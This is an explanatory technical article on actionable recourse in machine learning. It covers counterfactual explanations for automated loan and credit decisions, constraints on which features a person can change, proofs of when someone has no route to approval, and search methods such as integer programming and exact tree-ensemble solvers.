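# Actionable recourse: why valid counterfactual explanations can be unusable

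## Counterfactual explanations and what makes one usable

A counterfactual explanation tells a person which changes to their data would have led an automated system to decide their case differently. Banks, employers and public agencies use such systems to screen applicants, and a refused applicant tends to ask why they were refused and what would get them accepted next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations to help with both questions. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because they earn £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. The applicant learns what income would have been enough without having to understand the model.

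A counterfactual explanation can be true but unhelpful. "If you were ten years younger, we would have approved you" has the same form as an explanation about income. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) describe a mortgage applicant, Alice, who can act on advice to earn 10,000 dollars more or take a master's degree, but cannot lower her age. Alice needs *recourse*, a person's ability to change a model's decision through changes they can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, argued for studying recourse formally in machine learning.

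A *feature* is one recorded fact about a person, such as monthly income. A *classifier* is a function that takes a person's features and returns a decision, here approve or refuse. Many classifiers compute a score and approve anyone whose score reaches a *decision threshold*. Ustun and colleagues point out that the threshold affects recourse, because a person who has a way to get approved at one threshold may have no way at a stricter one.

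### The search for the closest changed input

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the applicant's features and $x'$ for a changed version of them. Wachter and colleagues look for the $x'$ closest to $x$ that obtains the desired output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term measures how far the output on the changed data $x'$ is from the target $y'$. The term $d(x,x')$ measures how far the changed data are from the applicant's own, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

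Training a neural network adjusts its weights to fit the data. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead, so an optimiser that can train the model can usually produce the explanation too. The search can get stuck at a point that is only locally best, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The next-best results can serve as alternative suggestions.

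The formula includes nothing about what a person can do. It treats age, race and income alike as coordinates, and the search moves whichever ones change the output most for the least distance. One of the test models in the 2017 article predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For a Black student with an exam score of 28.0, the search found that the model would predict an average grade if the score were 33.5 and the student were white. Wachter and colleagues present this as evidence that the model's output depends on race. A person could use it to challenge a decision, but it is useless as a plan of action because the student cannot change their race.

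"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" warns that a single counterfactual may rest on correct data that the person cannot change, and it proposes offering several different ones. That works only if at least one of them is possible for the person, which the search does not ensure.

### Valid, close, sparse, plausible

A suggestion is *valid* if the classifier gives the desired decision on the changed data, so that $f(x')=y'$. Researchers also report validity as a rate, usually the share of people for whom a method achieves the desired outcome, as *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines it. A method that returns nothing in the hard cases can still reach 100% if only the cases it answers are counted, so Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, divides by everyone who asked. Verma and colleagues note that validity also assumes the lender won't replace the classifier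 before the applicant comes back.

*Distance* needs a common scale, since a year of account history and a thousand dollars of income are different units. Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of spread:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value of feature $k$ and the median value in the dataset. A change in a feature that varies widely from person to person therefore adds less to the distance than an equal change in one that varies little. But how much people differ in a feature is a poor guide to how hard it is for one of them to change it. Age, for example, varies widely, but people can't choose to change it.

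The sum of absolute values also tends to give *sparse* suggestions, which change few features, while squared differences favour small changes to many features. On the law-school data, after the switch from squared to absolute differences, the suggestions no longer changed students' earlier grades, only their exam scores and, for Black students, their race. Sparsity makes an explanation easier to read, but it doesn't affect whether the person can control the features that change.

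A suggestion is *plausible* if the changed data could belong to a real person; *Fair Recourse for All* requires that the values not be outliers. Wachter and colleagues had reason to worry about plausibility because their search is nearly the same as the search for adversarial perturbations, tiny alterations that make an image classifier mislabel a picture. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images. For loan data, Verma and colleagues draw a short route from refusal to approval that ends far from any training data, and a longer one that stays close to the training data.

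A counterfactual can be plausible without being feasible, and the two properties are easy to confuse. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a Middle Eastern PhD student who cannot get a US visa for a conference. Students from other countries with similar records do get visas, so a counterfactual that changes the student's birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. Conversely, a person may take only feasible steps and end up with a combination of features so unusual that the model cannot classify it with confidence.

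### What a person can change

To keep impossible suggestions out, someone has to write down what is possible. Let $a_j = x'_j - x_j$ be the change in feature $j$. Karimi and colleagues sort features by whether the person can act on them, and Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, write the limits as conditions on $a_j$:

- A freely changeable feature, such as a bank balance, can move either way within its range.
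- A monotone feature can move in one direction only, so $a_j \ge 0$ or $a_j \le 0$. The highest degree a person holds can rise and cannot fall. (The word describes a limit on the person's changes, whatever the shape of the model.)
- An immutable feature, such as birthplace, has $a_j = 0$.
- A feature that is mutable but not actionable changes only as a result of other changes. A credit score is the usual example, and Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, use it too: nobody can set their own score, though it may move after regular debt payments.

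Limits on the size of a change fit the same scheme. *ElliCE* (2026) treats one-way features as a special case of features that must stay within a permitted range. The credit score fits less well, because its permitted change depends on what else the person does. A method that handles each feature separately must either hold the score fixed or let it change freely, and both are wrong.

Immutability, monotonicity and simple ranges are *separable constraints*, which one can check feature by feature. Other constraints link features together. For example, if a dataset records "married" and "single" in separate columns, changing one column requires changing the other.

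All the changes open to a given person under the stated constraints form that person's *action set*, written $A(x)$. The feature values the person can arrive at through those changes form the *reachable set*. With these in hand, Ustun and colleagues restate the search as

$$\min_a\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=\text{approve},\quad a\in A(x).$$

The 2017 formula lacks the last condition. With that condition added, the problem may have no solution. If the classifier rejects every point in the reachable set, the person has a *fixed prediction*, a decision that no change in their action set can alter.

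Definitions of "actionable" vary in how much of this they capture. *Fair Recourse for All* calls a suggestion actionable if it changes only features from a permitted list. This test excludes suggestions to change a person's birthplace, but it allows a suggestion to lower their level of education if education is on the list, because the list doesn't specify whether a feature may increase or decrease.

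### A loan example

Suppose a lender computes

$$\text{score} = 2A + I - U - L$$

where $A$ is years of account history, $I$ is monthly income in thousands of dollars, $U$ is the share of the card limit in use, in tens of percent, and $L$ is the number of past late payments. An applicant has $A=3$, $I=4$, $U=5$ and $L=2$, and so scores $6+4-5-2=3$.

The applicant's history $A$ grows only with time. They cannot add three years to it before next month's application, so $a_A=0$. Income can rise by at most 2, so $0\le a_I\le 2$. Card use can only fall, so $a_U\le 0$, and card use cannot go below zero. Late payments can only accumulate, so $a_L\ge 0$.

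If the lender approves at 8, the applicant is 5 points short. Adding 2.5 years of history would make up the difference, so that suggestion is valid but useless. Clearing the cards, which takes $U$ from 5 to 0, also adds 5 points, and the applicant can do it. An unconstrained search that measures distance in plain units returns the history change because it is 2.5 units, compared with 5 for the cards. Dividing each change by its feature's median absolute deviation reverses that result only if history varies less than half as much across applicants as card use does.

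If the lender approves at 10 points, the applicant needs 7 more. Paying off the cards adds 5 and the largest possible rise in income adds 2, so the only feasible way to get approved is to do both in full.

At a threshold of 11, the applicant needs 8 more points but can gain only 7 through feasible changes. Valid counterfactuals still exist, such as four more years of history, which would bring the score to exactly 11. None of them is feasible, so the refusal is a fixed prediction. The three cases differ only in the threshold.

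### Three quantities that studies measure

Researchers who test methods for feasibility count different things, which can lead to opposite conclusions. They may count how often a method's suggestions break the constraints, how often the suggestions still work once the impossible parts are removed, or how often people have any feasible route to approval, whether or not the method found one.

*Projection* is a rule for removing the impossible parts of a suggestion. It restores the original value wherever a change is impossible and keeps the other changes. For the applicant at threshold 8, the suggestion "1.5 more years of history, and card use down by 2" is valid, since $3+3+2=8$. Projection removes the extra history and leaves card use at 3, for a score of 5, so the lender refuses again. Yet the applicant could feasibly reach the threshold by clearing the cards.

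| Threshold | Suggestion | Score as suggested | Breaks a constraint? | Score after projection | Any feasible route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 more years of history | 8 | yes | 3, refused | yes |
| 8 | Clear the cards | 8 | no | 8, approved | yes |
| 8 | 1.5 more years, card use down by 2 | 8 | yes | 5, refused | yes |
| 8 | 1 more year, clear the cards | 10 | yes | 8, approved | yes |
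| 10 | Clear the cards, income up by 2 | 10 | no | 10, approved | yes |
| 11 | 4 more years of history | 11 | yes | 3, refused | no |

Suppose three applicants have these same data at threshold 8, and a method gives each of them a different one of the three suggestions that involve history. Each suggestion breaks a constraint, one of the three still works after projection, and all three applicants have a feasible route. Someone who reported only one of these figures could describe the method as failing completely, as working a third of the time, or as operating on a model that excludes nobody.

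Kothari and colleagues call a suggestion that breaks the actionability constraints a *loophole*. A list of evaluation measures published by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes the complementary measure, which is the fraction of counterfactuals that satisfy all constraints. It also includes a variant based on a harmonic mean of the constraints that each counterfactual satisfies. Giving partial credit can be misleading, because the suggestion of 2.5 more years satisfies three of the four constraints (the limits on income, card use and late payments) but doesn't help the applicant.

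*Feasible validity* is the share of people whose suggestion still obtains the desired decision when only possible changes are allowed. Where the constraints are separable, it can never exceed the share of people who have a feasible route, because a projected suggestion that works is itself such a route. The gap between the two consists of people whom the method fails although the classifier leaves them a way through. Low feasible validity may therefore reflect a bad search, a closed model or some of each, and the figure alone does not tell them apart. (With constraints that tie features together, projection can leave a person half married, and the result needs a further check.)

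Some methods return nothing for some people. At threshold 11 this is correct, because the person has no recourse. At threshold 8 it is what Kothari and colleagues call a *blindspot*, a failure to find a suggestion for a person who does have recourse. A method can have many blindspots even if it has no loopholes.

Luzio gives a real case that resembles the third row of the table. A model scored an applicant for a home equity loan at 0.151, against a threshold of 0.50. The recommendation was to pay the revolving balance down from 81% of the limit to zero and, alongside other changes, to raise the average age of the applicant's accounts from 38 to 74 months, which would have required opening them three years earlier. The applicant could pay down the balance, but by Luzio's figures that alone would raise the score only to about 0.35. Under projection, every method in the same study lost a substantial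 part of its validity on the two credit datasets tested.

### The datasets

Most experiments on recourse reuse a handful of public datasets, and five of them matter most here.

The FICO HELOC dataset contains applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. The credit-scoring company FICO released it for a 2018 challenge on explainable machine learning. Kothari and colleagues work with 5,842 applicants, treat length of account history and past delinquencies as immutable, and allow the share of revolving credit in use only to decrease.

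The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 borrowers, each labeled as a good or bad customer. Age, sex and foreign-worker status are typical immutable features, while savings and years at the current residence can only increase.

The Give Me Some Credit dataset covers 150,000 people and is used to predict financial distress within two years. Kothari and colleagues hold fixed age, number of dependents and any history of late payment. They allow income only to rise and use of credit lines only to fall.

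The Taiwan Credit Default dataset has records of 30,000 credit card customers and is used to predict who will default on an upcoming payment. Ustun and colleagues treat age, marital status and past overdue payments as fixed, and allow education only to increase.

The Adult Income dataset comes from US census records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The task is unrelated to lending, but the features raise the same problem. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) adds constraints in three steps. The first fixes sex and race and allows age only to increase. The second also fixes native country and allows education only to increase, and the third also fixes marital status.

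These datasets have no official labels for what people can change, so researchers supply their own, and they disagree. On Give Me Some Credit, Ustun and colleagues marked counts of late payments as changeable, and one of their printed lists of suggestions, for a 28-year-old, includes reducing the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from 1 to 0. Kothari and colleagues rule that out. On German Credit, Ustun and colleagues let applicants ask for a smaller or shorter loan, while Kothari and colleagues hold both size and duration fixed. On HELOC, Kothari and colleagues allow the average age of accounts to rise, which Luzio gives as an example of impossible advice.

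Age is classed as immutable in some studies and as one-way in others. Both labels rule out recommendations to get younger, but the one-way label allows a recommendation to wait. Two feasibility figures for the same dataset may therefore reflect different assumptions about what a borrower can do. Luzio marked a feature as changeable whenever its status was in doubt, so the losses in that study are lower bounds.

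## Formal results on when a feasible change exists

Given an action set, a refused person either has recourse or does not. Ustun and colleagues study their optimisation problem, finding the easiest action $a$ in $A(x)$ that leads to approval, for linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and approves anyone whose total is at least zero.

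The cost function can take many forms, as long as it is zero when nothing changes and never lower for a larger change than for a smaller one. It determines which feasible action counts as best, but does not affect whether a feasible action exists.

### What an infeasible problem proves

If the problem has a solution, that solution is the easiest way for this person to get approved. If it has none, the person has a fixed prediction. Showing that a prediction is fixed requires a method that covers the whole action set, such as the integer program that Ustun and colleagues use.

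For a linear classifier whose constraints are all separable, the check takes one line. Push every changeable feature as far as it will go in the direction that raises the score:

$$\text{best score} = w^\top x+\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j\,a_j^{\max}+\sum_{j:\,w_j<0} w_j\,a_j^{\min}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$, and $a_j^{\min}$ and $a_j^{\max}$ are the largest permitted changes downward and upward. If the best score is below the threshold, no permitted action reaches it. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, the best score is $3+2+5=10$.

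When constraints tie features together, this formula no longer applies, but a proof of infeasibility can still be short. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, use Farkas' lemma, a classical result about systems of linear inequalities. Either such a system has a solution, or one can multiply its inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. Take the same applicant at a threshold of 11, who needs 8 more points and can gain points only through income and card use:

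$$a_U-a_I\le -8,\qquad a_I\le 2,\qquad -a_U\le 5$$

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −1, which gives $0\le -1$. Anyone can check this proof by addition, without trusting the software that found it.

Farkas' lemma applies to continuous quantities, but many features are counts or yes/no answers. Lawless and colleagues prove that ignoring the whole-number requirement does not change whether a solution exists under many common constraints, including fixed features, features that can change in only one direction, and mutually exclusive categories. The proof requires that the constraints not overlap in certain ways. For example, no feature may belong to two category groups.

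A search that finds no feasible change does not prove that none exists. Some methods look only among people already in the dataset, and others generate many candidate changes and discard the impossible ones. Either kind can miss a feasible change. Kothari and colleagues therefore give a checking method three possible outputs: yes if it has found a feasible action that works, no if it has proved that none exists, and an abstention in every other case. DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals for one person, sometimes returns the error message "no counterfactuals found for the given configuration". Kothari and colleagues point out that the user cannot tell from this message whether the person has no recourse, the search was too weak, or the software has a bug.

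An impossible suggestion is no more conclusive. If the search of Wachter and colleagues recommends a change to an immutable feature, Ustun and colleagues note, one cannot infer that the person lacks recourse, because the search never looked specifically for a possible change. (They also describe that search as limited to changes observed in the training data. The 2017 formula contains no such limit.)

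### When everyone has recourse

Ustun and colleagues identify two situations in which no search is needed to tell whether a feasible change exists. In one, the classifier uses only actionable features and does not give everyone the same decision. The proof takes a refused person $x$ and any approved point $x'$. Since the person can change every feature, they can take the action $a=x'-x$, which leads to approval. This argument does not require the classifier to be linear.

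The result depends on a strong reading of "actionable", in which the person must be able to get from their own values to those of $x'$, whichever direction each feature has to move. Ustun and colleagues suggest that people who assess algorithms use the result as a screening question, asking whether those affected can alter all of the model's features "regardless of their current values". A yes/no feature such as holding a doctorate fails this test, because someone who has a doctorate cannot give it up.

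The other situation is a linear classifier in which all features are unbounded and at least one is actionable. Changing a single feature is then enough. If feature $j$ has a positive weight $w_j$ and the person's total is negative, they can raise that feature by any amount greater than $-w^\top x/w_j$. The proof needs a feature with a non-zero weight that the person can move "arbitrarily" far up or down. A feature that can move in only one direction is enough only if that direction raises the total. The result also depends on linearity. If a model's output stops responding to income above some level, being able to raise income without limit does not guarantee that a feasible change exists.

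### How a fixed feature shuts people out

Ustun and colleagues show that when every feature is bounded, as income is in practice, a linear classifier with even one immutable feature may leave some people without recourse. They prove this with a small counterexample. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of three yes/no features that anyone can change, subtracts two points for an immutable one, and approves at three points. An applicant with the immutable feature can reach at most one point, while an applicant without it can reach three. If the lender approved at one point instead, every applicant could qualify. Whether a model leaves anyone without recourse depends on how the weight of the fixed features compares with how much people can improve their scores by changing the others.

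Lawless and colleagues found a case of this in Pennsylvania's published sentencing risk assessment, which adds up points for 37 features, including age and gender, and classes an offender as low-risk if the total is under 5. The researchers held age and gender fixed and let everything else change, even criminal history, subject to logical consistency. They still found two groups, defined by age and gender, whose members could never get a low-risk rating. Each group is a confined region, their term for a part of the feature space in which everyone has a fixed prediction. The audit required only the scoring rules, not data about offenders.

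One might hope that such exclusions are a symptom of a poor model. Ustun and colleagues construct an example in which the most accurate classifier possible denies recourse. Each applicant has $d$ yes/no features, and the probability that they repay is

$$\Pr(y=+1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(\alpha-\sum_{j} x_j\bigr)}.$$

The most accurate classifier approves anyone whose probability of repaying is at least one half, which means anyone with at least $\alpha$ yes answers. With $d=3$ features and $\alpha=2.5$, applicants with three yes answers repay 62% of the time and those with two repay 38% of the time, so the classifier approves only those with three. If one of the features is immutable and an applicant lacks it, they can never have more than two yes answers, so the classifier will always refuse them.

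In general this happens when $d-1 < \alpha \le d$. If $\alpha$ were greater than $d$, the classifier would approve nobody. Repayment in this example is partly random, so no classifier can predict it perfectly. Ustun and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they introduce the example by saying that a classifier could predict perfectly and still deny recourse. But more data or better training would not remove the exclusion, because the classifier already uses the true probabilities. To give these applicants a route to approval, a lender would have to approve some people who are more likely to default than to repay.

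*Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to a simplified form of in-context learning, where a model predicts from labelled examples supplied along with the new case, without further training. Recourse is still guaranteed when features are unbounded but may not exist when they are bounded. The earlier reasoning applies because the model has a single linear attention layer, so its score is a weighted sum of the applicant's features. The weights depend on the examples, so an applicant's options can change when the examples do. The proofs do not extend to the language models used in practice, which are not linear in this way.

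### The limits on income and debt decide the answer

Many features have natural limits. A yes/no answer has two values, and a count of months out of the last six cannot exceed six. For income or debt, an analyst has to choose a limit, and that choice can determine whether a person has recourse.

One of the models that Ustun and colleagues trained on the Give Me Some Credit data has a weight of 0.000036 on monthly income, and their action set lets income range from 0 to 23,000. Consider an applicant who earns 5,000 a month, is half a point short of approval, and can change only their income. They need about 13,900 more a month, or about 18,900 in total. That is within the published limit, so they have recourse, but a limit of 15,000 would make their prediction fixed. With no limit, someone two points short would also have recourse, by earning about 55,600 more a month.

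The debt ratio, which compares monthly debt payments with income, ranges from 0 to 5,003 in the same action set. Its weight is small but positive, so an applicant could gain 0.35 points by taking on payments 5,003 times their income. The count of payments 60 to 89 days late also has a positive weight, 0.85, and may rise to 2. An applicant with none could add 1.7 points by paying late twice, about double the gain from moving income across its entire range. The published suggestions for a 28-year-old include raising that count from 0 to 1. An audit with these settings can count people as having recourse even when the only changes that would get them approved make them worse borrowers.

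Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits, so that an overly strict assumption doesn't lead them to declare a case hopeless. They accept that a model may then provide recourse only in name, because the changes required are drastic, and they expect such cases to show up as high costs. One of their cost functions measures the largest shift an action requires in any one feature, in percentiles of the population. An auditor can run the check once with loose limits and count the people whose minimum cost is above 0.5. These people would lose their recourse if nobody could move a feature by more than 50 percentiles. This method identifies applicants who would need an enormous income, but it helps less with late payments, where the objection is to the direction of the change.

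Dong and colleagues advise limits that are neither too loose nor too tight, which is sensible but hard to apply. Kothari and colleagues offer a more usable rule. They recommend auditing with only the constraints that all parties accept, even if the parties disagree about others, and using the results to flag harmful models but never to certify safe ones. Tightening a constraint can only remove actions, so a prediction that no action can change under generous assumptions also can't be changed under realistic ones, whereas recourse that exists under generous assumptions may disappear. The Pennsylvania finding is therefore strong, because it holds even if offenders could erase their criminal records.

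### What the cost of recourse depends on

For people who do have recourse, Ustun and colleagues derive an upper bound on its average cost. They assume that cost is proportional to the length of the change:

$$\text{average cost}\ \le\ p^+\gamma^+ + p^-\gamma^- + 2\,\gamma^{\max}R$$

The average is over everyone the classifier refuses, of whom a share $p^+$ would have repaid and a share $p^-$ would not. The $\gamma$ terms measure the part of the score that comes from actionable features, converted into cost. This quantity is positive when the actionable part agrees with the person's true outcome. $\gamma^+$ and $\gamma^-$ are its averages within the two groups, and $\gamma^{\max}$ is its largest magnitude for any refused person. $R$ is the share of refused people for whom the actionable part disagrees with their true outcome, for instance by lowering the score of someone who would have repaid.

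A developer can therefore lower the bound by making the actionable features track repayment more closely or by reducing the most extreme contribution they make to a refused person's score. The bound is more useful for guiding design than for calculating an actual value. Its proof derives the cost of the lowest-cost action from the actionable part of the score alone, but a refused person must make up the whole shortfall, including the part due to immutable features. The proof also assumes that a lowest-cost action exists, so developers cannot use the bound to identify who has a fixed prediction.

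### One-way features are enough

A model can leave people without recourse even if every feature it uses can change for someone. Kothari and colleagues illustrate this with 150 invented loan applicants and two yes/no features: whether the person has applied before, and whether they are 60 or older. Both features can change from no to yes but not back.

| Applied before? | 60 or older? | Would default | Would repay | Most accurate model | Combinations within reach |
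|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 25 | approves | all four |
| no | yes | 11 | 25 | approves | this one and yes/yes |
| yes | no | 12 | 25 | approves | this one and yes/yes |
| yes | yes | 27 | 15 | refuses | only this one |

Most people in each of the first three rows would repay, and most in the last row would default, so the most accurate model refuses only the last group. The 42 people in that group cannot become younger or undo an earlier application, so their predictions are fixed, including those of the 15 who would have repaid.

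The model does not meet the condition for universal recourse, even though it approves some people and both features can change. The people it refuses have already made the only change each feature allows. The only way to fix this using these two features is to approve all 42 refused people, which would raise the number of wrong decisions from 48 to 60.

Kothari and colleagues write that infeasibility arises only under constraints that are hard to build into an algorithm, not under simple ones such as immutability and monotonicity. But in their own example, monotonicity alone makes recourse infeasible. Their appendix also reports that, for a linear model on the HELOC data, adding monotonicity constraints raised the share of refused applicants with no available action from 0.1% to 14.1%.

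They also prove a guarantee that works for any type of model. A person has recourse if the share of repayers in a dataset whom the model wrongly refuses is smaller than the share whose features lie within that person's reachable set. The model then refuses too few repayers to have refused everyone in the reachable set, so it must approve at least one of them, and the person can change their features to match.

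In the example, 15 of the 90 repayers (16.7%) are in the last row. The most accurate model refuses exactly those 15, so its error rate among repayers equals the limit and the guarantee just fails to apply. A first-time applicant under 60 can reach all four combinations, so any model that approves at least one repayer gives that person a way to get approved. The guarantee is useful only when the dataset is dense enough, because with dozens of features, a person's reachable set may contain few other people or none.

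### Always returning an explanation

Some counterfactual always exists if we ignore whether the person can act on it. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine properties that one might want from a method that generates explanations. One of them, Success, requires the method to return at least one explanation for every person. Ordinary counterfactuals can meet this requirement because a classifier that uses at least two classes must put some point in a different class from the person's, and the values in which that point differs from the person's form a counterfactual. Ustun and colleagues use the same step to prove universal recourse, but they also assume that the person can move to that point.

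Amgoud and Cooper observe that requiring the features to be actionable "may lead to the violation of Success", but they do not prove this as a theorem. Actionability is not among their nine properties, and their impossibility results concern other combinations of properties. For instance, no method can always return an explanation that contains only new values and guarantees a different decision regardless of the person's other features.

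The two-feature example proves that no method can always return a counterfactual (Success) while suggesting only possible changes (actionability). For a person in the last row, every counterfactual involves getting younger or undoing an earlier application, so a method that suggests only possible changes has nothing to return. If the designer keeps Success and gives up actionability, applicants with fixed predictions receive impossible suggestions that look just like everyone else's.

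### How often this happens

None of these results establishes how often real applicants lack recourse. The guarantees of universal recourse require features that can change freely or without limit, and credit data rarely meet this condition because they include features like age and past late payments. The proofs that exclusion is possible use invented applicants. The number of real applicants with fixed predictions depends on the model, its threshold, the people who apply and the action set, so researchers have to count them. Even a complete count covers only the people in the dataset, and Lawless and colleagues show that a group in which every observed person has recourse can still include possible applicants who have none.

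## Enforcing constraints during the search

A method has to search within the action set to count people with fixed predictions or give a refused applicant advice they can use. Some methods write the constraints into the problem they solve. Others keep the search within the permitted range, copy from real people who share the applicant's fixed features, or discard impossible suggestions at the end. All of these approaches can keep a fixed feature such as birthplace from changing, but they differ in whether they can show that a person has no recourse and in how often they return no suggestion to someone who has recourse.

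Adding a constraint can't bring the best available suggestion closer, whatever the search method. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) prove this for a constraint of their own in *From Explaining to Enabling*, a study of insurance premiums, and the same argument covers immutability. The constrained search minimises the same distance over a smaller set of suggestions, so the minimum either stays the same or rises. It stays the same only if the closest unconstrained suggestion was already permitted.

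### Integer programming for linear classifiers

Ustun and colleagues turn the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables take only whole-number values. The user first lists the permitted changes to each actionable feature, $a_{j1},\dots,a_{jm_j}$ for feature $j$. Each listed change gets a variable $v_{jk}$, which is 1 if the plan uses that change and 0 if not. Another variable, $u_j$, is 1 if the plan leaves feature $j$ alone. The solver then looks for

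$$\min \sum_{j}\sum_{k} c_{jk}\,v_{jk}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j w_j a_j \ge -w^\top x,\qquad a_j=\sum_k a_{jk}\,v_{jk},\qquad u_j+\sum_k v_{jk}=1.$$

The sums over $j$ cover only the actionable features, and $c_{jk}$ is the precomputed cost of each change. The first condition requires the plan to make up the applicant's whole shortfall, and the last requires exactly one option per feature. An immutable feature has no variables, so the solver cannot change it. For a one-way feature, the user lists changes in one direction only.

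The loan applicant from the earlier example is 5 points short of the threshold of 8. Their income can rise by 1 or 2 units, and their card use can fall by 1 to 5. Since either can also stay the same, there are 18 possible plans, six of which add at least 5 points. Three of those six tie if the solver minimizes the total number of units changed, but if it minimizes the largest single change, the best plan is to raise income by 2 and cut card use by 3. At a threshold of 11, none of the 18 plans works, and the solver reports that the problem is infeasible.

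For lists of advice, Ustun and colleagues suggest a cost that grows as a person approaches the top of the population, on the view that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. Their formula rates the first move at 0.69 and the second at 0.11. (As printed, it gives both numbers a minus sign, because the fraction inside the logarithm is upside down.)

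In the experiments, the commercial solver CPLEX returned either a proven optimum or a proof of infeasibility in under a tenth of a second per person. A proof of infeasibility covers only the changes on the list, so a coarse list could make it seem that a person has no recourse when an intermediate change would have worked. With a linear classifier and separable constraints, including the largest permitted changes in the list avoids this error, and finer steps affect only how difficult the recommended change is.

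To save time, they drop any change that would lower the score by itself. This is harmless when every feature can move independently, but it can rule out useful actions when features are linked. Suppose a model has separate columns for renting and owning a home, worth 1 and 3 points. A tenant who buys a home loses 1 point and gains 3, for a net gain of 2. The shortcut drops the change that gives up renting because it lowers the score. Since exactly one column must be filled, the search then can't consider the purchase either.

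The same program can produce several suggestions. After each solution, the user adds a condition that excludes that combination of features and solves again. For the applicant at threshold 8, one plan uses the cards alone and another uses cards and income together. A third attempt is infeasible because income alone adds at most 2 points, so the list is complete.

An auditor can test whether a constraint removes recourse by running the audit twice, once with the feature fixed and once with it free to change. Ustun and colleagues did this on the Taiwan credit data and traced the missing recourse to one immutable feature, which records whether a person has ever defaulted on a loan.

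Since every cost is a proven minimum, an auditor can also compare models without wondering whether the search did worse on one of them. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the researchers trained one model on applicants of all ages and another with everyone under 35 left out, and set both to approve 10% of people. Under the first model, the median young adult could get approved without moving any feature by more than 14 percentiles. Under the second, they had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles or more. (The action set in this audit let people erase late payments, so the true figures are probably worse.)

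None of this carries over directly to other kinds of model. One can run the same program on a linear approximation of a non-linear classifier around the applicant, and it may well find a usable change. But if it finds nothing, only the approximation is known to have no solution, and the original classifier might still have one.

### Exact search in tree ensembles

Many of the strongest models for tabular data are tree ensembles. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds 5, until it reaches a leaf that holds a vote or a score, and the ensemble adds up the results. A small change to a feature usually leaves the output unchanged, so gradients don't help. But there are only finitely many cases to consider. If the trees compare income only with 3 and 5, the model treats all incomes between 3 and 5 the same.

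*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called CPCF. Each numerical feature has a whole-number variable that records which interval the changed value falls in, and each leaf has a yes/no variable that records whether the changed data reach it. Logical rules link the leaves to the intervals, and another condition requires the ensemble to predict the desired class. Constraints on the person apply directly to the feature variables. An immutable feature keeps its original value, while a person who earns 4 and whose income can only rise may stay in the middle interval or move to the top one.

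The study compares CPCF, which uses constraint programming, with three earlier exact methods. OCEAN uses integer programming with linear constraints, while MaxSAT and MACE translate the problem into logical formulas. The study ran each method on 2,500 queries per type of ensemble, except for MACE on boosted trees, which it does not support. The queries came from ten datasets, including German Credit and Adult Income, and each had a limit of 900 seconds. MaxSAT was fastest on forests in which every tree casts one whole vote, and CPCF was fastest where trees contribute graded scores. On German Credit, with graded scores, the median query took CPCF 3.4 seconds and OCEAN 13.9 seconds. Both proved optimality on more than 99% of queries across the study.

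Those times come from searches with no limits on what a person can change. Khouna and colleagues did run searches with and without a plausibility constraint, which they enforced with a second ensemble of 100 trees that detects outliers. Without the constraint, the share of plausible suggestions ranged from 18% on a dataset of seed measurements to 96% on Adult Income. Adding it made every suggestion plausible but raised the median time on German Credit to 12.2 seconds for CPCF and 50.7 seconds for OCEAN. Immutability should add much less time, because it fixes variables and adds no new trees. A person with no recourse may be a harder case, because the solver has to exclude every remaining combination. The experiments do not time that case.

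A solver that finishes returns the closest permitted suggestion or proves that none exists. If it runs out of time, it proves neither that a suggestion is the closest nor that none exists, although CPCF and OCEAN can still report the best suggestion found so far and a lower bound on the distance to any permitted suggestion. The main reason to use an approximate method instead is speed, but Khouna and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which such methods asked for changes more than ten times larger than necessary. They also warn that these errors may fall unevenly, so that some applicants are asked for close to the smallest necessary change while others are asked for much more burdensome changes without good reason.

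### Masking and clipping the gradient

For neural networks, most methods take repeated small steps in the direction that improves the prediction. Write $L$ for the quantity the search is trying to reduce and $\eta$ for the step size. The constraints enter through the update rule:

$$x'_j \leftarrow \min\Bigl(u_j,\ \max\bigl(l_j,\ x'_j-\eta\, m_j\,\tfrac{\partial L}{\partial x'_j}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The mask $m_j$ is 0 for immutable features, so the search never changes them, and 1 for all others. The limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the lowest and highest values of feature $j$ that the person can reach. If a feature can only increase, $l_j$ is the person's current value.

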